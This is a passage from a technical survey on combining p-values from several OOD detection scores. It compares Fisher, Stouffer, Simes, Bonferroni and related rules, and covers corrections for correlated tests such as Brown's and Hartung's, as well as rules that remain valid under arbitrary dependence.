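Opposite shifts still cancel after the scores are converted to p-values. These scores are already standard normal on in-distribution inputs, so Stouffer's rule turns each p-value back into its original score and adds the scores. The table gives the power of three rules at a 10% false-alarm rate.

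| Means under the shift | Stouffer (the sum) | Fisher | Simes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 55% | 53% | 47% |
| 1 and −1 | 10% | 20% | 26% |

Magesh and colleagues show that Simes has at least as much power as the better single score tested at half the false-alarm rate. Here that guaranteed minimum is 26% for both shifts. With K scores, the single score is tested at α/K, so the guarantee weakens as the number of scores grows. Against the first shift, Simes has eight percentage points less power than the sum. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the scores are to disagree.

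### Why no rule is best

Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, showed that no method of combining independent tests is optimal in general, and concluded that the choice should depend on the kinds of tests. This is because a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate can reject only 5% of all possible sets of p-values, by volume, so to reject more sets of one kind it must reject fewer of another. Which kind is more common among OOD inputs depends on the shift.

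According to Owen, Birnbaum began with one natural requirement. If a rule rejects the global null for some set of p-values, it must also reject when any of them becomes smaller. Birnbaum proved that every rule meeting this requirement is most powerful against some alternative in which small p-values are more common than large ones. All seven rules in the table meet it.

Some of those alternatives are unrealistic, and Birnbaum's second condition excludes the rules that depend on them. The condition applies to test statistics from an exponential family, such as the normal distribution, and requires that a rule that accepts two sets of statistics also accept every set on the straight line between them. A rule that fails this condition is inadmissible, meaning that another rule with the same false-alarm rate is never less powerful and sometimes more powerful.

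Wilkinson's rule can miss an input that is extreme on only one test. With two normal scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags an input only if both p-values are at most 0.22, or equivalently if both scores are at least 0.76. It therefore accepts the scores (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 3) as in-distribution, although each pair includes a score three standard deviations from the mean, but flags their midpoint, (1.75, 1.75). Edgington's rule has a similar weakness. With two tests at the same false-alarm rate, it flags an input only if the p-values sum to at most 0.32, so a p-value above 0.32 on one test prevents an alarm however small the other p-value is.

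The rule called "Pearson" in the table fails too, but Owen found that Karl Pearson never proposed it. Birnbaum had misread a description by Pearson's son Egon. Pearson's actual method runs Fisher's rule twice, once for unusually low statistics and once for unusually high ones, and uses the more extreme result. Doubling the smaller p-value corrects for the two attempts almost exactly, so a test at a nominal level of 1% has a true level between 0.9975% and 1%. Owen proved that this method is admissible for normally distributed statistics. It is most useful when the statistics probably shift in a common direction but nobody knows which. Owen came to it through a genetic study in which a gene's activity might rise or fall with age across 16 tissues.

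Fisher's and Tippett's rules do best in this analysis. Birnbaum found that both have an optimal property for one common testing problem, and Owen reports that Birnbaum regarded Fisher's rule as a kind of default.

### Which alternative suits which rule

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, worked out the alternatives for which particular rules are best. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test is based on the ratio of the data's density under the alternative to its density under the null. Each p-value has density 1 under the null. Suppose its density under the alternative is a·p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1, which rises steeply as p approaches zero. The logarithm of the ratio for K p-values is then K ln a − (1 − a) Σ ln pᵢ. Only Σ ln pᵢ depends on the data, so Fisher's rule, which uses this sum, is the most powerful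 test for every such a. The same argument gives the alternatives for which the other rules are best.

| Rule | Distribution of p-values under the alternative that suits it |
|---|---|
| Fisher | density proportional to p^(a−1), with a < 1: very small p-values are common |
| Pearson | density proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1), with b > 1: a gentler decline, with large p-values especially rare |
| Edgington | density proportional to e^(−bp) |
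| Stouffer | p-values from normal scores that all shift by the same amount |
| Tippett | one surprisingly small p-value, with the rest uniform between it and 1 |

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy found support for the scheme in a simulation that combined between 2 and 100 F-tests, whose p-values fit none of these descriptions exactly. When the test statistics were larger than expected, Fisher's rule had the most power and Pearson's did much worse. When the statistics were smaller than expected, the order reversed, and Tippett's rule could hardly detect the difference. Stouffer's rule and George's similar rule, which adds the logarithms of p/(1 − p), performed reasonably in both cases.

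As a rule of thumb, they recommend Fisher for positive data that become larger under the alternative, Pearson for positive data that become smaller, and Stouffer or George for roughly normal data. Dadalto and colleagues cite this advice in favour of Fisher's rule, since most OOD scores are positive. This is a weak argument, because a p-value depends only on the rank of a score. Taking the logarithm of a positive score can make it roughly normal, which would change the recommendation to Stouffer but leave every p-value the same. The choice of rule should depend on how the p-values of OOD inputs are distributed, which cannot be inferred from the sign of the score.

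Heard and Rubin-Delanchy consider Tippett's rule very hard to justify in practice because the alternative for which it is optimal is so contrived. However, a rule can have good power against realistic alternatives without being optimal for any of them. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) compares rules in simulations with one p-value per coordinate of the data. When the departure from the null affected only a few coordinates, Fisher was the weakest method in the study, and tests built on it had 0.04 to 0.29 less power than the corresponding tests built on Simes. Fisher was competitive when the departure affected many coordinates, although Simes still had higher power in one version of the comparison (0.691 versus 0.642).

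Both patterns occur among real OOD scores. When Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 detectors for a network trained on ImageNet, Tippett's rule reached an AUROC of 97.2% on photographs of textures, ahead of Fisher at 96.4% and Pearson at 94.1%. Three of the detectors exceeded 97% alone on this dataset and several others were below 86%, so most of the evidence came from a few tests. The order reversed on NINCO, a hand-picked set of images from classes absent from ImageNet, where Pearson reached 84.9%, Fisher 84.3% and Tippett 80.9%. Twelve of the 14 detectors scored between 77% and 83% on NINCO, and none stood out. Fisher was first on neither dataset but had the best average over all eight datasets, at 89.8%, followed by Stouffer at 89.6%. Wilkinson came last at 86.5%.

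### A rule designed for OOD scores

In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) derived a rule from an alternative hypothesis they considered plausible for OOD inputs. Like Stouffer, they convert each p-value to a z-value, written here as uᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) so that large values are suspicious. They model the uᵢ as independent standard normal variables for in-distribution inputs. For OOD inputs, the uᵢ are still independent with variance 1, but each has an unknown mean μᵢ of at least ε, a small positive constant. Reehorst and Schniter call this the negative-means problem because suspicious values are low in their notation.

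If the means were known, the most powerful test would use the weighted sum Σ μᵢuᵢ, which is Stouffer's rule with more weight on the scores that shift most. Since the best weights depend on the unknown means, no single test is the most powerful for all of them when there is more than one score. A generalised likelihood-ratio test, or GLRT, gets round this by filling in whichever permitted means make the observed data most likely. Here the most likely μᵢ is uᵢ itself, or ε if uᵢ is below ε. With these values, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per score:

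- uᵢ²/2, if uᵢ ≥ ε
- εuᵢ − ε²/2, if uᵢ < ε

The detector flags the input when the sum is large. With ε = 0.25, the value Reehorst and Schniter use, the four terms for input A are 3.52, 0.35, 0.07 and −0.09, which add up to 3.85. The sum for B is 4.18, so B ranks as more suspicious, as it does under Fisher's rule. The two rules behave similarly because, far out in the tail, uᵢ²/2 grows at nearly the same rate as Fisher's −ln pᵢ. Contrary evidence counts for a little more than in Fisher's rule and much less than in Stouffer's. A p-value of 0.99 lowers the GLRT sum by 0.61 and Stouffer's by 2.33.

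Reehorst and Schniter say they do not expect the scores to be independent in practice. Their formula assumes independence, but dependence need not distort the false-alarm rate, because they can set the threshold on held-out inputs. When comparing rules, they set each rule's threshold on the in-distribution test images so that every rule had the same measured false-alarm rate.

### How the rules compared on 24 scores

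The experiments used small image-recognition networks. One type, CSI, is trained without class labels to match differently cropped and coloured copies of the same photograph and to recognise how far an image has been rotated. Reehorst and Schniter computed 24 scores per image, six kinds for each of four rotations. The six kinds included the similarity to the closest training image, the maximum softmax probability and a Mahalanobis distance.

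In the first two experiments, the in-distribution data were CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and the OOD images came from four other datasets. In the third, each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was OOD in turn, and the networks learned the other nine. The comparison also included the average likelihood ratio (ALR), a rule that other statisticians developed for finding a few signals among many tests.

| Rule | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, one class left out | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, CIFAR-10 |
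|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLRT | 0.9677 | 0.9928 | 0.8239 | 86.2% |
| Fisher | 0.9670 | 0.9926 | 0.8147 | 86.2% |
| Stouffer | 0.9670 | 0.9916 | 0.8177 | 86.3% |
| Simes | 0.9564 | 0.9889 | 0.8172 | 80.1% |
| Bonferroni | 0.9554 | 0.9883 | 0.8157 | 79.2% |
| ALR | 0.9343 | 0.8747 | 0.7425 | 77.1% |

The GLRT has the highest average AUROC in all three experiments, but with CIFAR-10 its lead over Fisher and Stouffer is only 0.0007. Out of 10,000 random pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image, it would rank about seven more correctly than they would. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it ties with Fisher and trails Stouffer by 0.1 percentage points. Reehorst and Schniter don't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

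The GLRT's lead also comes almost entirely from one dataset, CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, both Fisher and Stouffer had a higher AUROC than the GLRT on SVHN and LSUN. On CIFAR-100, the GLRT reached 0.9064, compared with 0.9031 for Fisher and 0.9033 for Stouffer. Reehorst and Schniter also used CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to examine the effect of ε before fixing ε at 0.25, so this pairing is not an independent test of the rule. They did not tune ε for each dataset, which would have required OOD examples.

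The gap between rules that use all the p-values and rules that depend on the smallest ones is much larger. With CIFAR-10, Fisher detected 86.2% of the OOD images and Bonferroni 79.2%, which suggests that many of the 24 scores carried some evidence. When one class was left out, the two rules performed about equally on average, but the better rule depended on the class. For deer, one kind of score had an AUROC of 0.90 and the others had 0.74 or less. At a 25% false-alarm rate, Bonferroni detected 85.4% of the deer and Fisher 76.1%. For dogs, three more kinds of score had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.80, and Fisher detected 80.1% while Bonferroni detected 69.5%.

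Reehorst and Schniter also tried building the correlations between in-distribution scores into the GLRT instead of assuming independence, but average AUROC fell from 0.9677 to 0.9311 with CIFAR-10 and from 0.9928 to 0.9787 with SVHN. This change gives less weight to the combinations of scores that vary most among in-distribution inputs, and in these experiments those combinations tended to be the best at separating OOD images. Modelling the correlations of in-distribution scores therefore need not improve power, because the correlations of OOD scores may be different and are unknown.

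The choice of scores mattered more than the choice among the better rules. In the experiment with one class left out, the GLRT had an average AUROC of 0.8452 with only the four softmax scores, one per rotation. Adding the other twenty scores lowered it to 0.8239, a drop more than twice the gap between the GLRT and Fisher on all 24 scores. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, adding the same twenty scores raised the detection rate from 82.6% to 86.2%. Reehorst and Schniter acknowledge as a limitation that their method has no way to choose the scores in advance.

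## What correlation between tests does to a combined p-value

Fisher's and Stouffer's rules assume that the p-values are independent. When the p-values are positively correlated, both rules raise more false alarms than their stated rate, while Bonferroni's rule raises fewer. If the correlation can be estimated, Brown's correction brings the false alarm rate of Fisher's rule close to the stated one.

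### Two sources of dependence

One source of correlation is that all the tests use the same input. Dadalto and colleagues point out that a typical in-distribution input tends to look normal on every useful score. A blurred but genuine photograph of a cat may look abnormal on several scores at once. This correlation comes from the scores and the data, so a larger calibration set does not reduce it.

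The other source of correlation is a shared calibration set, which matters most when one score tests a whole batch of inputs. If the calibration scores are unusually low, every new input ranks too high among them, and all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the p-values of any two in-distribution inputs have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs.

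With 1,000 calibration inputs this correlation is only 0.001, but a large batch contains many pairs. For a batch of m inputs and a calibration set of n, the correlation multiplies the variance of Fisher's statistic by about 1 + m/n. With 10 inputs in the batch and 1,000 in the calibration set, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 5.1%. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the rate is 20.5%, and for still larger batches it approaches 50%.

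Bates and colleagues correct for this by dividing the statistic's distance from its mean, 2m, by √(1 + m/n). Dividing the whole statistic would shrink the mean too and make the test too cautious. With a batch of m = 300 inputs and n = 100 calibration inputs, the correction is equivalent to raising the 5% threshold from 658 to 716. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) uses the same formula, which reduces to the ordinary Fisher test when the calibration set is much larger than the batch.

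When several scores of a single input use the same calibration images, the main problem is correlation between the scores. Sharing the images does not by itself make the p-values dependent. If two scores are independent on in-distribution data, so are their p-values, because each p-value is computed from a different score's values on those images.

### Four copies of one test

Suppose four scores are so similar that they always give the same p-value, p. Fisher's statistic is then −8 ln p. The 5% threshold for four independent tests is 15.5, and the statistic exceeds it whenever p is below e^(−15.5/8), or about 0.144. Since p is uniform on in-distribution inputs, the false-alarm rate is 14.4% instead of 5%. The rate is higher because Fisher's method combines four copies of one p-value as if they were independent evidence.

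With 14 copies, the false-alarm rate is 22.8%. The relative error is larger for stricter tests. At a nominal level of 0.1%, four copies give a rate of 3.8%, which is 38 times the nominal level.

The table shows how the other rules behave with four copies at a nominal level of 5%.

| Rule | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1.25% |
| Tippett | 1.27% |
| Simes | 5.0% |
| Fisher | 14.4% |
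| Stouffer | 20.5% |
| Edgington | 26.2% |
| Pearson | 28.9% |
| Wilkinson | 47.3% |

When the four tests are copies of one another, Bonferroni and Tippett are too cautious because they correct for four chances of a small p-value when there was only one. The five rules below Simes treat agreement among the p-values as evidence, even though copies always give the same p-value.

Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, found a similar pattern when the tests were only partly correlated. They combined the p-values of genetic variants within each of 30,910 genes. Variants in the same gene are often inherited together, so their tests are correlated. Disease status was random in this part of the study, so every positive result was a false alarm. On average, Bonferroni and Tippett produced too few false alarms, and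 Fisher and Stouffer produced too many. As the correlation increased, Bonferroni's false-alarm rate fell further, while the rates of Fisher and Stouffer rose.

Simes has the right rate for four copies because its statistic, the smallest of 4p, 2p, 4p/3 and p, equals p. It also remains valid under positive regression dependence, which roughly means that when one p-value is larger, the others are at least as likely to be large. One-sided tests on jointly normal scores meet this condition if none of the correlations is negative.

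Bates and colleagues proved that the condition holds for the p-values of different inputs that share a calibration set. Their theorem does not cover several scores of the same input, and real OOD scores may not be jointly normal. Anyone who uses Simes without a further correction is therefore assuming that the condition holds for the particular scores they combine.

### Brown's correction for Fisher's rule

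*A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) notes that Fisher's statistic has no closed-form null distribution even for two correlated normal tests. In 1975, Morton Brown proposed approximating this distribution with a chi-square distribution multiplied by a constant, c, with adjusted degrees of freedom, k′.

Let T be Fisher's statistic for K tests. Each term, −2 ln pᵢ, has mean 2 and variance 4. The mean of T is therefore 2K, whether or not the tests are correlated. Its variance includes the covariance of every pair:

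Var(T) = 4K + 2 Σ Cov(−2 ln pᵢ, −2 ln pⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

A chi-square variable with k′ degrees of freedom, multiplied by c, has mean ck′ and variance 2c²k′. Setting these equal to the mean E and variance Var of T gives

c = Var/(2E) and k′ = 2E²/Var.

The corrected test compares T/c to a chi-square distribution with k′ degrees of freedom. If the tests are independent, c = 1 and k′ = 2K, so the corrected test is the same as the ordinary Fisher test.

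For four copies, each of the six pairs has a covariance of 4, so the variance is 16 + 48 = 64. The mean is 8, which gives c = 4 and k′ = 2. The approximation is exact here because T is four times −2 ln p, and −2 ln p has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The threshold rises to 24.0, and the test flags an input only when p is at most 0.05.

### Estimating the covariances

For one-sided tests on normal scores with correlation ρ, Kost and McDermott published a convenient formula in 2002:

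Cov(−2 ln pᵢ, −2 ln pⱼ) ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³.

They obtained it by fitting a curve to numerically computed covariances. *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) later derived an exact series, whose first three coefficients agree with these to three decimal places.

The next table applies the formula to four tests with the same correlation between every pair. The false-alarm rates are for the uncorrected rules at a nominal level of 5%. The rates for Fisher's method at the three intermediate correlations come from Brown's approximation.

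| Correlation | Fisher, uncorrected | Stouffer, uncorrected | c | k′ | Corrected Fisher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 8.00 | 15.5 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 11% | 1.65 | 4.86 | 17.9 |
| 0.50 | 11% | 15% | 2.36 | 3.39 | 20.0 |
| 0.75 | 13% | 18% | 3.14 | 2.54 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 14% | 21% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 24.0 |

Even a modest correlation does much of the damage. At 0.25, Fisher's false-alarm rate is already nearly twice the nominal level.

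Two-sided tests need a different covariance formula, about 3.91ρ² plus small terms, so their covariance is never negative. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.98, compared with 1.81 for one-sided tests. In Cinar and Viechtbauer's simulations, which used two-sided tests, the two-sided version of Brown's method controlled false alarms better than the one-sided version. Its false-alarm rate averaged about 5% and varied less from gene to gene than that of any other method they tried.

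Both formulas assume normal scores. The empirical Brown method avoids this assumption by estimating the covariances from the data. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* used it to merge studies that were correlated because they shared healthy control samples. Conformal p-values similarly share a calibration set. For an OOD detector, the simplest approach is to compute T for many held-out in-distribution inputs and use its measured variance.

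Another kind of correction replaces K with an "effective number of tests", which is K for independent tests and 1 for copies of the same test. One common formula calculates it from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and gives 3.25 for four tests with pairwise correlations of 0.5. The resulting Fisher threshold is 16.4, well below Brown's 20.0, and leaves a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Cinar and Viechtbauer tried four such formulas, and none brought the average false-alarm rate of Fisher's or Stouffer's rule close enough to 5%.

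### Hartung's correction for Stouffer's rule

Stouffer's rule divides the sum of K z-values by √K, which is the sum's standard deviation only if the tests are uncorrelated. If the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the variance of the sum is K + K(K − 1)ρ. Hartung's 1999 correction divides by the square root of this variance instead. For four copies of the same test, ρ is 1 and the divisor is 4 rather than 2, so the combined z-value equals the z-value of the single test.

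As Dadalto and colleagues describe it, the estimate of ρ is 1 minus the variance of the z-values within each input, averaged over in-distribution data. The estimate is 1 if the tests are copies of one another, since the variance is then 0, and 0 if the z-values are independent, since the average variance is then 1.

If the z-values are jointly normal and ρ is known, the corrected statistic is exactly normal, even far into the tail. But converting each score to a z-value makes it normal on its own and does not make the scores jointly normal. Z-values computed from correlated two-sided tests are not jointly normal, which may explain why a similar correction by Strube left slightly too many false alarms in Cinar and Viechtbauer's simulations.

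### Errors in the far tail

Brown's correction matches the mean and variance of Fisher's statistic, but these do not determine how often extreme values occur. Suppose three of four tests are copies and the fourth is independent. The statistic has mean 8 and variance 40, so c = 2.5 and k′ = 3.2. Its exact distribution is easy to calculate in this case, so we can check the approximation against it.

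| Nominal false-alarm rate | Actual rate with Brown's correction |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 0.0001% | 0.00034% |

For a large threshold t, the exact probability of exceeding t shrinks roughly like e^(−t/6), while the fitted probability shrinks roughly like e^(−t/5). The ratio of the exact probability to the fitted one therefore grows as the test becomes stricter.

Zhang and Wu found much larger errors in simulations with up to 50 tests and many patterns of correlation. Brown's correction was accurate at a nominal level of 5%, but at 0.00025% the actual false-alarm rate was at least ten times too high in more than a quarter of the settings, and 200 times too high in some. A detector that checks a million images at that level should raise two or three false alarms, but at 200 times the nominal rate it would raise 500.

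Their alternative also uses the skewness and kurtosis of the statistic, which describe its asymmetry and the weight of its tails. It controlled false alarms well at every level they tested when the scores were normal. With heavier-tailed scores, its false-alarm rate was up to about twice the nominal rate at the strictest level. For a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, Brown's simpler correction is usually adequate.

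### The ranking stays the same, but the threshold changes

Brown's correction does not change AUROC, as Dadalto and colleagues note when they apply it to their detector. It divides every input's statistic by the same constant and converts the result to a p-value using the same curve. Inputs with larger statistics still get smaller p-values, so the ranking stays the same. Hartung's correction also preserves the ranking when the scores have equal weights.

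Without the correction, Fisher's rule flags both of the earlier inputs, A with one strong signal and B with four weak ones. If the tests have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the correction raises the threshold to 20.0. A's statistic of 17.4 is below that threshold and B's 20.8 is above it, so the detector flags only B. A's combined p-value rises from 0.026 to 0.081 and B's from 0.008 to 0.043, so B still ranks as more suspicious.

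A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a detector's stated false-alarm rate is correct. Haroush and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier detector that combined p-values from different network layers as if they were independent. That detector could still rank inputs, but its final output was not a valid p-value.

The ranking stays the same only if all inputs share the same constants. If a detector estimated c and k′ separately for each predicted class, the order of two inputs with different predicted classes could change.

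### Tests that agree on in-distribution data but not on OOD data

Tests that are highly correlated on in-distribution data may each still be useful, because power depends on how they behave on OOD inputs, which can't be determined from calibration data.

Suppose two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.9 on both in-distribution and OOD inputs, and a shift raises both means by one standard deviation. At a 5% false-alarm rate, either score alone detects 26% of the shifted inputs and the corrected Stouffer rule detects 27%, so the second score adds little. If the scores were independent, the rule would detect 41%.

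Now suppose the shift raises only the first score. The corrected Stouffer rule detects 13% of the shifted inputs, while a two-sided test on the difference between the scores detects 61%. Because the scores normally move together, a disagreement between them is strong evidence of a shift. The usual combination rules cannot use this evidence, since lowering a p-value never removes an alarm under them. With a test on the difference, raising the second score lowers its p-value but may remove the alarm by bringing the two scores back into agreement.

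This advantage depends on the direction of the shift. Zhang and Wu warn that transforming correlated statistics to make them independent often reduces power. In Reehorst and Schniter's OOD detection experiments, for example, modelling the in-distribution correlations lowered AUROC.

Haroush and colleagues found that the p-values from a network's layers were strongly correlated, which increased the variance of Fisher's statistic and, they argue, reduced power. As a milder remedy, they grouped layers whose p-values were weakly correlated with each other, applied Fisher's rule within each group, and combined the resulting p-values with Simes' method. This improved detection only marginally.

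Results on known OOD datasets give some indication of which scores are redundant. In Dadalto and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-50, the AUROCs of the energy score and of ODIN, another score based on the network's outputs, differed by at most 0.8 percentage points on all eight OOD datasets. The energy score and the nearest-neighbour distance differed much more, with the energy score ahead on photographs of places (90.0% to 83.0%) and the nearest-neighbour distance ahead on textures (97.6% to 88.4%). Large differences in opposite directions show that each score detects some shifts better than the other, but two scores with similar AUROCs may still flag different images.

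## Rules that hold under any dependence, and what they cost

Brown's and Hartung's corrections need an estimate of how the tests are correlated. Other rules need no estimate because they keep the false-alarm rate at or below its stated level however the p-values depend on each other, but they have less power. At a 5% false-alarm rate, none of these rules flags input B, which has four weak signals, although Fisher's rule gives it a p-value of 0.008 if the tests are independent.

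### Bonferroni and other counting rules

Under the global null, each of the K p-values has probability at most α/K of falling at or below Bonferroni's threshold of α/K. The probability that at least one does is therefore at most K × α/K = α.

The Bonferroni bound is exact when no two p-values ever fall below the per-test threshold together. With four tests and an overall level of 5%, the false-alarm rate is then 5%, compared with 1.25% when all four are copies of one test.

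A similar argument covers rules that require several small p-values. Under the global null, the expected number of p-values at or below t is at most Kt, so the probability that k or more are this small is at most Kt/k. Multiplying the kth smallest p-value by K/k therefore gives a valid combined p-value, as Rüger showed in 1978. Setting k = 1 gives Bonferroni, k = K/2 gives twice the median, and k = K gives the largest p-value with no correction. The guarantee requires choosing k before seeing the p-values.

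### Averages multiplied by a constant

In *Combining p-values via averaging*, Vovk and Wang (2019) studied the generalised mean, ((p₁ʳ + … + p_Kʳ)/K)^(1/r). It is the arithmetic mean for r = 1, the harmonic mean for r = −1, and approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0. None of these means is a valid p-value by itself, but each becomes valid when multiplied by a large enough constant.

For the arithmetic mean, the constant is 2. Suppose the mean of the p-values is at most t on a set of outcomes with probability ε. Each p-value averages at least ε/2 over that set, because its average is smallest when its values there are spread evenly between 0 and ε. The mean of K such p-values therefore also averages at least ε/2, so t is at least ε/2, which means ε is at most 2t.

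The same argument with logarithms gives the constant for the geometric mean. The average of ln p between 0 and ε is ln ε − 1, so the constant is e, about 2.72. The exact constant is 2.66 for four p-values and within 1% of e for five or more.

The argument fails for the harmonic mean, because the average of 1/p between 0 and ε is infinite. Its constant grows with the number of tests, K. Vovk and Wang give the constant as (y + K)²/((y + 1)K), where y is the positive solution of y² = K((y + 1) ln(y + 1) − y). For K = 4, y is 4.12 and the constant is 3.22.

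For very large K the constant behaves like ln K, but it approaches that value slowly.

| Number of tests | ln K | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.56 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 7.46 |
| 400 | 5.99 | 9.07 |

Using ln K with only a few tests therefore breaks the guarantee. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) used ln K to merge p-values from three layers of a language model. With a constant of 1.10 instead of 2.75, a test at a nominal 5% is guaranteed only a false-alarm rate below 12.5%. A safe and simple choice is e ln K, which is 3.77 for four tests.

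### Simes with the Benjamini–Yekutieli factor

The Simes rule can also raise too many false alarms under some kinds of dependence. In 1983 Hommel showed that multiplying its p-value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K makes it valid under any dependence. This factor is usually named after the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, which also uses it. It is 2.08 for four tests, 3.25 for 14 and 5.19 for 100.

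A points system shows where the factor comes from. For four tests at a 5% level, four steps of width 0.006 cover the interval from 0 to 0.024. A p-value in the first step scores 1 point, in the second 1/2, in the third 1/3 and in the fourth 1/4. A p-value above 0.024 scores 0. If the corrected Simes rule raises an alarm, then for some m at least m of the p-values lie within the first m steps. Each of these scores at least 1/m, so the total is at least 1.

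Under the null hypothesis, a uniform p-value receives 0.006 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.0125 points on average, so four of them receive 0.05 in total. The total is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1 with probability at most 0.05, which bounds the false-alarm rate. The proof needs no assumption about how the p-values depend on each other, because averages add under any dependence. The factor 2.08 enters through the step width of 0.006, which is 0.05 divided by 4 × 2.08.

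### The price for inputs A and B

The table applies the rules to input A, with p-values (0.004, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60), and input B, with (0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09).

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.016 | 0.24 |
| Simes × 2.08 | 0.033 | 0.19 |
| Harmonic mean × 3.22 | 0.0496 | 0.24 |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Twice the median (second smallest) | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | 0.58 | 0.15 |
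| Largest p-value | 0.60 | 0.09 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first three rules flag A and no rule flags B. No other rule that holds under any dependence could flag B either, provided the rule is non-random and raising a p-value never lowers its combined p-value. The four tests might be copies of one another, in which case all four p-values are at or below 0.06 on 6% of in-distribution inputs. A rule that gave (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06) a combined p-value of 0.05 or less would flag all of these inputs and exceed its 5% limit. B's other three p-values are larger than 0.06, so its combined p-value must also be above 0.05.

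Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, proved a stricter limit for rules that don't depend on the order of the p-values. No such rule can return less than the uncorrected Simes value, which is 0.016 for A and 0.09 for B. Bonferroni reaches this limit for A, and taking the largest p-value reaches it for B, so no such rule can do better in either case.

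Their proof constructs a dependence that forces the limit. For B, suppose that with probability 0.09 the four p-values are 0.0225, 0.045, 0.0675 and 0.09 in random order, and that otherwise all four equal 1. Each p-value is valid on its own. A rule that ignores order gives the same result for every ordering. That result occurs with probability 0.09, so it must be at least 0.09 to be a valid p-value. B's p-values are at least as large as these four, so its result must also be at least 0.09.

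The loss of power from allowing any dependence is easiest to see with Fisher's rule, which depends only on the product of the p-values and so can be stated as a limit on their geometric mean. For four independent tests at a 5% level, the rule flags an input whose geometric mean is at most 0.144. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% under any dependence, the limit has to fall to 0.019. B's geometric mean is 0.074, so the detector flags it if the tests are assumed independent but not if any dependence is allowed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this loss of power the "price for validity" in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*.

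### Sharper versions of the same rules

Some of these rules could be more powerful and still hold under any dependence. Twice the arithmetic mean is an example, because it counts a p-value of 0.60 against an alarm much more than one of 0.10. Vovk and colleagues showed that a rule of this type can be improved if, when testing at level α, it distinguishes between p-values above α. Their improved versions of the mean rules therefore cap large p-values. For A, the cap lowers the harmonic result from 0.0496 to 0.032, the geometric result from 0.31 to 0.16, and the arithmetic result from 0.58 to 0.55. None of the results for B changes meaningfully.

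They also improved the corrected Simes rule. Their version, which they call the grid harmonic rule, raises an alarm whenever the points in the proof above add up to at least 1. For example, the p-values (0.010, 0.017, 0.023, 0.90) are worth 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0 points. The total is 1.08, so the new rule flags the input at the 5% level. The corrected Simes rule gives a combined p-value of 0.064 and does not flag it. The two rules are identical for up to three tests, and both give A and B the same results as before.

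The gain is larger when there are many tests. Vovk and colleagues simulated a million normal tests, nearly all with pairwise correlations of 0.9, and shifted the means of 1,000 of them by five standard deviations. The grid harmonic rule had clearly more power than Bonferroni and the corrected Simes rule, which had the least. A detector with two scores gains nothing, because Bonferroni is then the only rule that treats both scores the same and cannot be improved.

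Further gains are possible if the p-values are exchangeable, as they are when a detector repeats one procedure on several random splits of the data. In *Combining exchangeable p-values*, Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024) replace twice the mean with a running version. They compute twice the mean of the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, and take the smallest. If four splits give 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.04 in that order, twice the overall mean is 0.10, but the running version gives 0.04.

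The user must fix the order of the p-values without looking at them, because the order affects the result. If the same four p-values arrive in the order 0.09, 0.04, 0.05, 0.02, the running version gives 0.10, which is no improvement. Gasparin and colleagues showed that exchangeability cannot improve any rule that ignores order. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) finds that exchangeability does not help Bonferroni, whose constant K stays the same.

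P-values from different scores, such as energy and the Mahalanobis distance, are generally not exchangeable. Shuffling them at random makes them exchangeable, but the decision then depends on the shuffle. For A, the running mean is small enough for an alarm only if 0.004 comes first, which happens in a quarter of shuffles, while Bonferroni flags A regardless of the order.

### The Cauchy combination test and the harmonic mean p-value

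Two popular tests have more power than the rules that hold under any dependence, but they may be invalid under unusual kinds of dependence. The kinds of correlation that distort Fisher's rule barely affect them. Liu and Xie's Cauchy combination test turns each p-value into tan(π(1/2 − p)), averages the results to get T, and converts T back to a p-value as 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. Wilson's harmonic mean p-value method takes the harmonic mean of the p-values without the worst-case constant and treats small results as approximate p-values.

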